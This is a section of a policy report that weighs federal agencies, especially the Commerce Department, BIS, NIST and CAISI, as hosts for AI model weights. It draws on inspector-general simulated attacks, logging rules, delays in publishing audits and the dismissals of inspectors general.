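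## Testing detection and response: simulated attacks by auditors

Late patches and guessable passwords let outsiders into a network, and an employee who decides to steal files is already inside. In both cases, the agency's remaining defense is to detect the activity and stop it before the files leave. Auditors can test that defense with a simulated attack, an authorized exercise in which they act like intruders and record how the defenders respond. The Commerce Department's inspector general has published reports on three simulated attacks since 2022, covering the Census Bureau, the Office of the Secretary and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the defenders did badly in all of them.

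### The stages of incident response

NIST's guidance divides incident response into stages, starting with preparation. The imaginary agency, whose file server holds model weights, writes a response plan, installs monitoring tools and decides who may take the server offline at night. Detection and analysis come next. Suppose an alert shows the backup program's account reading the weights at an odd hour. An analyst has to work out whether this is an attack and what else the account has accessed.

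Containment means stopping further damage, perhaps by disconnecting the server. Eradication means removing everything the intruder left behind, including any other ways back in, and fixing the weakness that let them in. The agency can then recover by returning the server to normal use, and review what went wrong. Recovery can't make copied files secret again, so an agency that holds weights depends mostly on quick detection and containment.

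A team called a security operations center usually does this work, using two main kinds of tool. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers, where it watches for malicious activity, raises alerts and can often block the activity. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools detect or block sensitive data leaving the network. An agency needs both, because EDR may detect nothing malicious when an employee emails a file to a friend. DLP tools flag only what staff have set them up to flag, which is why EPA's let three test emails through.

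### Why a live test is stronger evidence

An auditor can review documents to confirm that an agency has a response plan, the right tools and people assigned to watch them. A live test checks whether all three work together.

Commerce OIG's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS' Cybersecurity Incident Response Program* (2023) reports that contractors at the Office of the Secretary, which manages the Commerce Department, had assessed the software protecting the office's laptops by interviewing staff and reading the security plan. When the auditors tested the software itself, they found that nobody had changed the vendor's default password, so any user could have switched the protection off. A contractor had also left one module in a mode that recorded suspected attacks without blocking most of them. Interviews could have missed both problems, because an official could have truthfully said that the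 software was installed and running.

Coverage statistics have the same weakness. GAO found that 16 of the 23 large civilian agencies reported having EDR on at least 80 percent of their laptops, servers and other endpoints by August 2023. That figure doesn't measure whether agencies had set up the software properly or had anyone reading the alerts.

Live tests are limited too, because they cover only the actions the testers try on the days they try them. Failing a test is therefore stronger evidence about an agency's security than passing one.

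Many tests also begin from "assumed compromise," which means the testers start inside the network. At BIS, they played either an attacker who had already broken in or a malicious insider, and a few trusted officials helped them arrange it. Starting inside saves the time they would otherwise spend looking for a way in, but the results don't measure how hard it is to get in, so a bureau with excellent outer defenses could still do terribly. The starting point is realistic for an agency that holds weights, though, because a disgruntled employee, or one paid by a foreign power, would also start inside.

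### The test of the Bureau of Industry and Security

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls, which restrict foreign access to weapons-related goods and advanced technology. Its files obviously interest foreign intelligence services, and the China-based hackers who broke into Commerce email in 2023 also reached BIS accounts. The Commerce inspector general's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a test of three BIS networks, which the auditors called A, B and C for security reasons. BIS and the department each ran a security operations center that monitored the networks.

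On Network A, the defenders detected nothing, even when the testers tried to set off alarms. None of the machines the auditors checked had EDR. The network's security plan required it and listed it as a control inherited from the department, an entry BIS management had last verified in 2022. But EDR was marked as out of scope in the list of shared controls. BIS staff thought the department was providing EDR, but nobody was. In this case, a careful document review would also have found the problem, because the plan and the list contradicted each other.

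Staff could have used the EDR on networks B and C to search for intruders who had not triggered an alert, a practice called threat hunting. The department's standard makes threat hunting optional, and BIS had chosen not to do it. The testers went unnoticed for about nine days, until they deliberately did things they expected the software to catch. A real intruder who kept quiet might have stayed much longer, so the nine days don't measure how quickly BIS finds intruders.

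Once alerts appeared, BIS staff responded, but their measures were incomplete:

- They disabled a user account the testers were using but not the administrator account that belonged to the same user.
- They blocked one of the testers' internet addresses on Network B but left it open on Networks A and C.
- They disabled every administrator account they thought the testers had taken over, but the testers' existing connection stayed active.

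Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never found the root cause of the simulated breach, which was hidden software the testers had installed. The bureau's response plan was little help because it told staff to remove an intruder's tools without explaining how. After the security team locked the testers out, the BIS help desk gave the testers an administrator password without checking who they were. Many devices shared that password.

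The testers also sent more than 100,000 fictitious records, including Social Security and passport numbers, out of the three networks. BIS had no data loss prevention tool or equivalent. Its security team discovered the loss four days later, when it analyzed the incident.

Model weights take up far more space than 100,000 records, and an unusually large transfer is easier to spot if someone is measuring traffic, so the test doesn't prove that BIS would have missed a theft of weights. But the nine-day delay would have left plenty of time to copy a large model. A connection carrying a steady 10 megabits per second, about as much as a few video calls, moves nearly a terabyte in nine days, which is roughly the size of a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each.

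Several of the bureau's internal barriers also failed. BIS had restricted outside connections to Network B, which holds more sensitive data than the other two networks, but a configuration error let the testers bypass the restriction. Other errors let them move from Network A, which had no EDR, to Networks B and C. On Network B, an application that handles export licenses could not limit users to their own cases, so a single account gave access to all the trade applications. A host that keeps weights on a separate network should test that separation from its least protected network, not just from the internet.

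BIS employees logged in with cards or with devices that generate one-time codes, but their old passwords still worked, as at the Interior Department. The testers guessed 847 of 6,638 passwords, or 13 percent, a smaller share than Interior's auditors had cracked. Of the guessed passwords, 814 were the default that the help desk gave every new account without requiring the user to change it. Random starting passwords alone would have prevented 96 percent of the successful guesses.

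The testers also found 20 files containing about 120 usernames and passwords in plain text. Three employees had stored login details for a classified system on an unclassified network, two of them in full and one in part. Those accounts were inactive or had expired passwords by then, and the department judged the risk to be low. The auditors pointed out that the details had probably once been valid, and that people often change an old password only slightly.

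BIS's cards and login devices were strong, and its staff reacted quickly to some alerts. The bureau agreed with all 13 recommendations, which included installing EDR on Network A, adopting threat hunting, writing detailed response procedures and finding a way to stop sensitive data from leaving. In a letter of May 15, 2025, described in FedScoop's *Watchdog*, it indicated that it had already acted on some of them, including by scanning for plain-text passwords and generating strong ones.

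### Two earlier Commerce tests and one by CISA

The Office of the Secretary did even worse in March 2022. The testers carried out more than 70 actions over six days, and the office's security team missed over 98 percent of them. The department's security center noticed one by chance while updating a tool that combines security data. The auditors described their attacks as simple enough for a low-skilled intruder, so the result probably understates what a skilled one could do.

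The auditors also transferred fictitious personal records more than 30 times without being detected. Ten of these transfers contained 100,000 records each, the threshold at which CISA considers a loss a major incident. A data loss prevention tool blocked one other transfer, but the team that ran the tool took no action and told neither security center.

The office's staff then destroyed some of the evidence by running malware scans on the affected laptops before making exact copies of the drives. They also struggled to decrypt the laptops for the department's investigators, which delayed the work by up to two weeks. The department's center had to ask for replies or updates 24 times. After a real attack on an agency holding model weights, the developer would need to know quickly whether the weights had been taken, and an agency that responded this way might never be able to determine that.

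Officials blamed staff turnover, reorganizations and a lack of resources, but they could not show Commerce OIG evidence that they had set priorities for security work in the previous two years. Fixing the default password required little money, yet the office took 24 days to do it after the auditors reported it.

According to The Record's *Census Bureau disputes Inspector General claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access*, the inspector general found that a team hired to simulate an attack on the bureau had gained undetected access to a domain administrator account, which typically controls most of the users and machines on a network, and had been able to reach personal information. The bureau objected that it had knowingly let the team into its systems. If so, the test doesn't show that outsiders could have broken in. But the objection doesn't address the more important finding,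 that the team took over a powerful account without anyone noticing.

CISA ran a more demanding exercise at an unnamed civilian agency in early 2023. It gave no notice, imitated a foreign government's hackers over a long period, and then worked with the agency to improve its defenses. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reported that the team broke in and went undetected for five months. The exercise tested the outer defenses that an assumed-compromise test skips, and CISA found those weak too.

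The agency had not separated parts of its network well enough and was not collecting logs properly. SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency* noted that the agency also relied on "known-bad" detection, which looks for signs of attacks defenders have seen before. Someone trying to steal the weights of a valuable model has good reason to use methods they haven't seen.

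### What Commerce has fixed

Commerce agreed to all 14 recommendations about the Office of the Secretary. Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists reports with unimplemented or unresolved recommendations as of March 31, 2026. The list includes neither that test nor the Census test, so the department has probably completed the recommendations from both. That is good evidence of effort but weaker evidence of working defenses, because the same auditors had reproduced some flaws that the department had closed.

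More than nine months after the report, all 13 of the BIS recommendations were still open. BIS may have finished part of the work on some of them, and some require large changes, such as properly separating the networks. But installing EDR on one network and disabling unneeded passwords are routine tasks, and nine months is a long time to leave them open at a bureau that foreign governments want to break into.

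The department was also slow to apply lessons from one bureau to another. In March 2023, the inspector general told it to remove default passwords from the Office of the Secretary's software and to review that office's DLP tools. The evaluation of BIS began 14 months later and found hundreds of accounts with a default password and no DLP at all. The 2023 recommendations covered only the Office of the Secretary, so the department could complete them all without changing anything at BIS. Anyone considering another Commerce bureau as a host shouldn't assume it has made either set of repairs.

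A similar evaluation of the International Trade Administration, completed in January 2026, remains unpublished.

### Logs, and what an agency can reconstruct

If nobody catches a thief in the act, the agency needs logs to work out afterwards what happened. On the imaginary file server, good logs would show which account opened the weights and when, how much data the server then sent, and to which address. Without them, the agency might know that someone had got in but not whether they had taken the weights.

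OMB introduced detailed logging rules in 2021, after the SolarWinds compromise, and gave agencies until August 2023 to reach the advanced tier. Twenty of the 23 large civilian agencies missed the deadline. GAO found three at the basic tier and 17 at tier 0, which OMB called "not effective." The three that met the deadline were the Small Business Administration (SBA), the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture (Government Executive, 2023). SBA's success fits its later level 5 rating for incident response.

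The agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical difficulties and limits on the sharing of threat information. According to slides on GAO's findings published by the National Academies, 16 of 24 agencies needed more people for incident response, and eight of 23 cited staffing as an obstacle to logging. One official estimated that the team responsible would have to triple in size. Storage was also expensive, as Federal News Network explained, and agencies needed advanced tools to analyze so much data.

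GAO recommended that 19 agencies, including Commerce, fully carry out the logging rules. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025) still listed logging among 23 open recommendations for Commerce's chief information officer that August. All 19 logging recommendations were open in May 2026, the month OMB withdrew the rules they referred to. GAO plans to check what the agencies have done under the replacement rules. Until it does, an open logging recommendation means only that an agency had not proved it complied with the old ones.

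*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) replaces the old rules and argues that they made agencies keep vast quantities of data with no clear use. This is a fair criticism of the old rules, which 17 of 23 agencies had barely begun to meet. The new minimum is well suited to investigating a theft because agencies must collect logs that identify who did what, which items someone opened, changed or destroyed, and how much data an incident affected. The new rules do not apply to national security systems or to certain Defense Department and intelligence systems.

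The deadlines run from the day CISA published technical guidance to go with the rules, which was August 20, 2026 (Barmettler, 2026, *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*). Agencies' logging plans were therefore due on November 18, and the first maturity deadline is December 18.

| Level | Deadline | Equipment with usable logs | Required events covered by alerts | How long logs last |
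|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | December 18, 2026 | 50% | Under 50% | Retrievable for 6 months |
| Intermediate | February 16, 2027 | 80% | 50–70% | Retrievable for 12 months |
| Advanced | July 6, 2027 | 90% | At least 70% | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 |
| Optimal | None | 95% | At least 95% | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |

Analysts can query searchable logs immediately, but someone has to restore retrievable logs from storage first. The memorandum is inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its list of minimum requirements sets six months, but its table requires six months only at the optimal level, which has no deadline. An agency could therefore meet every deadline by keeping logs searchable for three months.

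The intrusion in CISA's exercise lasted five months. At the advanced level, investigators who discovered it at the end could immediately search the last three months of logs but would have to restore the first two. At the basic level, the earliest logs would be a month from deletion. An agency that holds weights should keep its logs longer than the rules require, which is affordable for one server that few people use.

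The new scale improves on the annual FISMA ratings by setting a system's overall level at the lowest it reaches on any element, so good storage can't compensate for missing alerts. Agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, and a host should be able to give the level of the particular system that would hold the weights. CISA's guidance must emphasize high-value assets and high-impact systems, so an office that had left its file server at a moderate rating could find that server far down the agency's list for better logging.

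Logs are of little use during an attack if nobody looks at them. The auditors at BIS obtained system logs from all three networks, including the one where defenders had detected nothing. CISA's guidance addresses this problem with a self-assessment of whether logs are usable and arrive in time, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. Checking whether agencies' answers are accurate will require a live test.

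### How far a few targets can stand for the government

These tests do not give a failure rate for federal agencies, because the inspector general did not choose targets at random. According to Commerce OIG's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), the office directs the reviews it initiates to the areas with the highest risk to the department or the greatest impact on it. Such an area could be a bureau with weak defenses, or one like BIS whose work is unusually sensitive. Three of the four tests also come from a single department and audit office, and CISA chose which of its exercises to publish.

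FEDweek's *Another Simulated Attack Finds Weakness in Agency Cyber Defenses* placed the BIS test in a series of similar findings by inspectors general at Commerce and several other agencies. That series may leave out agencies that did well, since a test that finds nothing wrong is unlikely to attract coverage.

GAO's logging review is better evidence about the government as a whole than the simulated attacks are, because it covered all 23 large civilian agencies. It found most of them at tier 0, the bottom of the scale. The review measured compliance with a demanding rule, not the ability to catch an intruder, so some tier 0 agencies may have had decent defenses. Still, given both the review and the simulated attacks, it is reasonable to assume that a civilian agency would be slow to detect an intruder unless a recent test of that agency shows otherwise.

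The causes of the failures are relevant to more agencies than the scores are. Any bureau can wrongly assume that its parent department provides a safeguard, and any help desk can give out the same starting password for years. An agency that may host model weights can check for both problems within days, without waiting for an auditor to simulate an attack. Commerce's bureaus may have to wait some time for such a test. The inspector general's 2026 plan includes a review of detection and response at FirstNet, the national network for emergency services, but none at NIST.

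## Finding what the public record leaves out

The unpublished evaluation of the International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce bureau that promotes US exports, is one of many gaps in the public record. Anyone judging an agency that might hold model weights should list the gaps before drawing a conclusion. For the imaginary agency's file server, the list could start with patching, access control and detection, and give the latest published audit of each, the systems the auditors tested and when they tested them. An entry may be blank because nobody has looked, because the auditors kept their findings private or because the system is classified. Some of the audits listed will be too old to use.

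Inspectors general often announce a review when they begin it, so an announcement with no matching report may mean that there are unpublished findings. Commerce OIG announced its test of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in May 2024 and published the results 13 months later. A review that was announced much longer ago than that and still has no report is worth asking about, though the office may have dropped it.

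### Reports that auditors finished but did not publish

In January 2025, Commerce's inspector general began a review of how well ITA detects and responds to cyber incidents, announcing it in a notice titled *Evaluation of the International Trade Administration’s Cyber Incident Detection and Response* (2025). A year later, Commerce OIG (2026) posted a web page under the same title in place of the finished report. According to that page, ITA said it had acted on the issues auditors identified, and the department asserted that the report was controlled unclassified information (CUI) and should not be released. The public therefore knows that the auditors found problems, but not how many, how serious they were or whether ITA's fixes work.

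Bad results wouldn't by themselves explain the decision to withhold ITA's results, because Commerce OIG published the terrible results at BIS. The CUI label doesn't fully explain it either. The inspector general of the Defense Department, also called the Department of War (DoW), marked the cover of a June 2026 summary on patching as CUI, but the summary is still on a public website (DoW OIG, 2026).

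Inspectors general can decide for themselves what to post. The inspector general of the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) told managers that the office decides this for all its reports, in a letter accompanying NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's FY2025 Financial Statements* (2026). On the ITA page, however, Commerce OIG gave only the department's view that the report should stay private, without endorsing or disputing it.

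The public record on the National Archives has a more recent gap. On June 30, 2026, the agency's inspector general alerted managers to weaknesses found through internal penetration testing, in which testers usually attack from inside the network. The public version of the alert, NARA OIG's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Identified During the Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 FISMA Audit* (2026), consists of two sentences, which give the date and explain that the auditors wanted managers to fix the vulnerabilities immediately.

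Other auditors remove only a few words. Reg Report's *Audit produces 10 recommendations for improving NCUA info security* (2025) quotes an audit of the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which regulates credit unions. The agency was late to fix flaws on its workstations and on something else, which the auditors redacted. The redaction hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether the agency generally patches on time, but a reader asking about a particular server can't tell whether it was the redacted item.

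There is a good case for withholding some findings. The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Information Security Management Program* (2026) explains that FISMA requires inspectors general to protect information that could harm security if disclosed, in proportion to the risk. A report on incident detection can be particularly useful to an intruder because it may describe which actions the defenders fail to notice. If the agency held model weights, publishing those gaps before they were fixed could help someone steal the weights.

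This argument is strongest for something like the National Archives alert, which the auditors sent while the weaknesses were fresh. It weakens as the agency makes repairs, and ITA says it has already acted. Auditors can also protect sensitive details without withholding a whole report. In the BIS report, they called the networks A, B and C and still explained what had gone wrong on each. Unless the ITA findings are unusually hard to separate from sensitive details, Commerce could probably release a shortened version without giving attackers much help.

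A reader can ask the agency how many findings a withheld report contains, how many are rated critical or high, and how many the auditors themselves have confirmed as fixed. These numbers would be of little use to an attacker. An agency may have a legal reason to withhold even these, but it is then asking the reader to trust it without evidence.

### National security systems

Auditors do examine classified systems, but the agency head chooses the evaluator. An inspector general may do the work or hire a firm. The Justice Department's inspector general hired the accounting firm KPMG for the fiscal 2025 audit of the FBI, which does both law enforcement and intelligence work, and published a short summary of the audit in March 2026.

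KPMG found weaknesses at the FBI in four of the ten FISMA domains and made 12 recommendations. It also found that the FBI still had vulnerabilities related to three recommendations from earlier audits. DOJ OIG did not publicly name the four domains, describe any of the recommendations or indicate whether the problems affected classified systems. EPA's inspector general, by contrast, published a score and comments for each of 25 metrics. DOJ OIG cautioned that it had reviewed KPMG's work only for compliance with auditing standards, not to reach its own conclusion about the FBI's security.

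Even less is public about the Defense Department. Its inspector general announced a review of the department's fiscal 2025 FISMA compliance in December 2024 and finished it with an advisory on July 16, 2026. The public page for DoW OIG's *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) mentions recommendations but includes no findings. According to the page, the results do not fully represent the department's overall FISMA rating, so even the full advisory would not provide the whole rating.

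A lack of published findings about these systems doesn't show whether they are secure. The Defense Department inspector general's public page could read the same whether the underlying findings were good or bad. Finding 13 published failures at BIS and none on a military network shows only that BIS's auditors publish more. If an agency proposes to keep weights on a classified network, it is useful to ask whether someone with a clearance who works outside the agency has read the network's latest evaluation and will vouch for it.

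### How old the published findings are

Published findings can be a year old by the time anyone outside the government reads them. The dates of three fiscal 2025 audits show how long publication can take.

| Audit | Starting date | Publication | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | July 29, 2025 (inspector general filed the scores) | July 14, 2026 | 350 days |
| FBI | September 17, 2025 (date of KPMG's report) | March 2026 | About 6 months |
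| Veterans Affairs | September 30, 2025 (end of the fiscal year) | July 27, 2026 | 300 days |

The starting dates differ because the three offices disclosed different things. Auditors usually do much of their testing before the fiscal year ends, so many of the Veterans Affairs findings were probably older than 300 days.

MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees* reports that Veterans Affairs objected to its audit partly because, in the department's view, the auditors had not fully reflected the current state of its program. FedScoop quoted the department's argument that many of the recommended actions were already under way or done. The department also said it had cut the number of remediation plans more than a year old by 93 percent.

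These claims may be true, but the public can't check them yet. VA OIG (2026) expressed no opinion of its own on the program and left the findings to CLA, the accounting firm it hired. CLA will check the repairs in its fiscal 2026 audit. If that audit takes as long to appear as this one did, it will come out in late July 2027. An agency that disputes an old finding can settle the matter sooner by letting an outsider repeat the test.

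Long delays aren't inevitable. The National Archives' inspector general (NARA OIG) issued *Audit of NARA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025) on September 30, 2025, the last day of the fiscal year it covered. Sikich, the accounting firm that did that audit, finished the credit union regulator's even faster. NCUA OIG's *National Credit Union Administration Implementation of the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) is dated August 11, seven weeks before the fiscal year ended. Both agencies are small, which probably helps.

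The delays also predate the recent cuts to inspectors general. EPA OIG issued its fiscal 2023 audit in August 2024, 310 days after that fiscal year ended. It issued its fiscal 2024 audit 184 days after year-end and its fiscal 2025 audit 287 days after.

Delaying publication can give an agency time to repair a weakness before attackers read about it. EPA planned to fix its data loss prevention tool about six weeks before its inspector general published the failed email test. But anyone deciding about a host in the meantime may rely on an older, more favorable report without knowing that a worse one is finished.

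### The dismissals of inspectors general

Since January 2025, the offices that produce most of this evidence have lost leaders and staff. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. CBPP (2025), a policy research group that opposed the dismissals, put the number at 17 and counted 28 offices without a Senate-confirmed head in November 2025.

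A president may remove an inspector general, but Congress tightened the procedure in 2022. The president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to each case. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general, none of them from Commerce, sued in February 2025. They argued that the president had given neither the notice nor the reasons, and asked for reinstatement and back pay.

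Government Executive reported that the White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats." In court, the government argued that the law unconstitutionally intruded on the president's powers. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, supported that position in a brief for a former Transportation Department inspector general. The group argued that presidents can normally remove the officials they appoint at will, that the Supreme Court's few exceptions don't cover inspectors general, and that reinstating the eight would make executive officials less accountable.

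Critics argued that the dismissals removed an independent check on the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren called them a "purge," according to PBS's *Trump fires more than a dozen independent inspectors general at government agencies*. Senators asked the president for the reasons the law requires but had received no response by that September, CBS News reported. In *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, Newhouse (2025) reported that lawmakers from both parties feared the administration's later moves would discourage whistleblowers and weaken inspector-general offices.

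Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the president had obviously broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight. According to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*, she reasoned that the president could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later, so losing those 30 days was not an irreparable harm. She postponed ruling on back pay until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member.

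In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the ruling covers only the commission's members and that its wider effects are hard to predict. The law on inspectors general also differs because it requires notice and reasons but does not limit those reasons. In July 2026, Judge Reyes ordered both sides to prepare for motions that could decide the rest of the case without a trial.

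### Whether the remaining auditors are independent

Some of the new inspectors general have close ties to the officials they oversee. Katz and Alms (2026) reported in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* that Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the Veterans Affairs secretary before becoming the department's inspector general. She has since become head of CIGIE, the council of inspectors general. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, a commentary on executive power, calls it "largely, but not entirely, correct" that the president now controls the inspectors general, and puts much of the blame on Congress.

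The cybersecurity audits support the second half of that judgment. Mason's office published the critical fiscal 2025 audit of Veterans Affairs over the department's objections. Publishing it is only modest evidence of independence, because the law requires the audit and an outside firm wrote the findings. But a compliant office could have pressed for a softer report or obscured the details, and Mason's office did not visibly do either.

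At Commerce, the public record shows a change at the head of the audit branch. Frederick Meny signed the January 2025 notice about ITA as assistant inspector general for audit and evaluation. By June, when Commerce OIG published the BIS report, Kevin Ryan held that job in an acting capacity. Ryan signed one of the harshest reports in the federal record, even though someone in a temporary post may be reluctant to antagonize a department. EPA's fiscal 2025 audit and the National Archives' also came from offices without a permanent head. Acting leadership is a reason to read favorable reports more carefully, but it doesn't justify disregarding unfavorable ones.

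### Fewer auditors and a smaller CISA

Losing staff may affect the record more than changing leaders. By August 2026, the average inspector general's office in a cabinet department was more than 19 percent smaller than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service. A report by House Democrats, covered in Bloomberg Government's *DOGE ‘Starved’ Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026), found that Treasury's office had lost nearly a third of its staff. Many departures came through the administration's effort to shrink the federal workforce, which offered employees months of paid leave if they resigned. But a Washington Post investigation, summarized in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *U.S. Government Inspectors General Systematically Losing Independence Under Trump*, found that the offices had shrunk faster than the government as a whole.

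The president has asked for further cuts. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* puts the proposed cut at 21 percent for Commerce's inspector general, compared with an average of 12 percent across the cabinet departments. Congress may not approve them. Government Executive noted that it rejected many of the agency cuts he sought for fiscal 2026.

Katz and Alms found that cabinet inspectors general issued 15 percent fewer audits in the first half of fiscal 2026 than in the same months of 2020 through 2024. The decline may be uneven because every agency must still have its annual FISMA evaluation. A shrinking office is more likely to drop optional work such as simulated attacks, which produced the most revealing evidence about Commerce.

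Published reports can also become harder to find. CIGIE hosts the websites of dozens of inspectors general and runs Oversight.gov, which collects reports from across the government. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* describes how OMB decided to withhold CIGIE's fiscal 2026 funding, which left CIGIE unable to operate. Oversight.gov was working in mid-2026, when it carried the National Archives alert. A reader who finds nothing there can also check the agency's website and its inspector general's semiannual reports to Congress.

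Cuts at CISA affect a different part of the evidence, because CISA runs the dashboards that track agencies' patching and sometimes attacks agencies to test them. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* from FDD, a think tank that follows national cybersecurity policy, described "steep workforce and budget cuts" at CISA, called for Congress and the administration to restore its funding, and criticized unstable leadership at CISA and Commerce. The report is mainly concerned with CISA's support for companies that run critical infrastructure, so it doesn't show how much help federal agencies have lost. An agency that counts on CISA to watch its network should be able to name the services it still receives and say when CISA last tested the network.

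## Building a file on one host: the Commerce Department, NIST and CAISI

CAISI is an office inside NIST, a bureau of the Commerce Department, and has no inspector general of its own. A file on CAISI as a possible host therefore has to start with the department's audits and then narrow to NIST and CAISI. NIST may inherit safeguards from the department, and CAISI may inherit them from both. Auditors score the department every year and have tested a little of what NIST runs, but CAISI's own computers do not appear in any of that work.

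### The department's scores

Commerce OIG's yearly report, *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025), gives three years of the department's FISMA scores.

| Fiscal year | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Commerce never reached level 4, the usual mark of an effective program, in any function. Adding scores is a crude way to compare agencies, but Commerce's five scores for fiscal 2022 total 12, compared with 13 each for Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management and 14 for the Small Business Administration. Inspectors general rated all three of those other programs not effective that year.

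The inspector general blamed slow progress mainly on inconsistent work across the department's hundreds of systems, where controls were "largely not implemented." Leaders had also failed to make bureaus install a required security tool. The department's scores are therefore a limited guide to NIST's security, because a department can score level 2 while one bureau follows every rule and another ignores most of them.

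The lack of progress predates the scores in the table. FCW's *IG report points to weaknesses in the Commerce Department's infosec program* (2022) described an audit that found no overall improvement in more than five years. Together with the later scores, that suggests roughly eight years without much change, although the audit questions changed during that time and the inspector general credits the department with small gains. The same audit found that system security plans were often inaccurate. A host's list of inherited controls comes from such a plan, so it needs to be checked against the equipment.

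The fiscal 2024 scores are two years old, and the next set is the most important addition to make to the file. Commerce OIG announced the fiscal 2025 audit on April 7, 2025, and it was due to cover the new Govern function for the first time. The challenges report of December 2025 still relied on the 2024 scores. In its March 2026 semiannual report, Commerce OIG described only the audit of publicly reported flaws as technology work from the previous six months, and repeated that the department's program "still cannot be considered effective overall." The September 2025 semiannual report covers the months right after the announcement, so it is the next place to look. Scott opened the fiscal 2026 evaluation in April 2026.

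In the 2025 edition of the inspector general's challenges report, cybersecurity was the department's "number one" challenge, and IT security opened the first section. The newer edition, Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2026), dated October 1, has three new headings: national security and American business interests, stewardship of taxpayer dollars, and reliable services. According to an excerpt from Targeted News Service, the first of these is the department's primary challenge. None of the headings mentions technology, but cybersecurity could fit under national security or reliable services, so the headings aren't evidence that the department's defenses improved and matter less than the scores in the full text.

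### Staff, old software and unfinished work

Officials in the chief information officer's office told the inspector general that they were managing a 35 percent staffing shortfall. They gave the figure while discussing deadlines for adopting AI, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall was in security. It also covers the department's central office, not NIST's technology staff. The shortfall is still a bad sign, because the inspector general warned that cuts to staff and contracts would make the department's security program harder to run. As one remedy, the inspector general suggested cautiously letting AI take over some of the security work.

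The office also reported that its highest priority had become keeping current operations going, with modernization second. Many of the department's software systems are more than 30 years old and no longer supported, which usually means nobody writes patches for them. NIST was supposed to move to new financial and grants systems in 2023, but by December 2025 both moves had slipped to 2026. Although nobody would store model weights in an accounting system, an old system on the same network can give an intruder a foothold, and keeping it running takes staff away from other work.

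GAO listed 23 open recommendations for Commerce's chief information officer in August 2025, compared with 95 for the State Department's in January 2026. The lower number doesn't mean Commerce is the safer host, because GAO had reviewed State unusually closely. GAO's list also excludes requests from Commerce's own inspector general, such as the 13 repairs that the Bureau of Industry and Security had not finished by March 2026.

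The department's yearly financial audit also provides evidence about security. Accountants have to examine the computers behind an agency's accounts, since anyone who can alter the records can falsify the totals. For fiscal 2025, the accounting firm KPMG reported significant deficiencies in Commerce's general information technology controls and in its monitoring of service organizations, which are outside companies that do work such as processing payments. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but serious enough to bring to the attention of those in charge. KPMG examined financial systems, not laboratories, but general controls include who can log in and who approves changes, so a second set of auditors found problems in the same areas.

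Investigations also belong in the file, because they record what insiders did. In December 2025, the inspector general closed a case about a contractor with administrative access to Census Bureau systems. The contractor had used that access to take files unrelated to the job and had given sensitive contracting documents to their employer. An administrator at a host could take model weights in a similar way.

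### What auditors have found at NIST itself

The Commerce inspector general's website lets readers filter reports by bureau, which is a useful start, but the filter misses a lot. In November 2026, the dozen newest entries included two filed under NIST. One was an audit of how NIST checked companies' eligibility for semiconductor subsidies, and the other announced an audit of manufacturing awards. Neither concerns the security of NIST's network. The newest challenges report was filed only under the Office of the Secretary, although the previous edition had a whole section on NIST's buildings. Readers therefore also need to search department-wide reports for the bureau's name.

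The best technical evidence about NIST is the 2024 audit of the department's monitoring program. The auditors found a NIST-run system well protected from outsiders, but they took over parts of it from inside. NIST's chief information officer was among the joint recipients of some of Commerce OIG's recommendations, including one for a technical control to prevent improper changes to the live system. Those recommendations are more useful to the file than any department-wide score, because anyone building the file can ask NIST whether the control now exists and who tested it. The later criticism of NIST's vulnerability database, which Smith reported, is about how NIST manages a public service and is not evidence about its own defenses.

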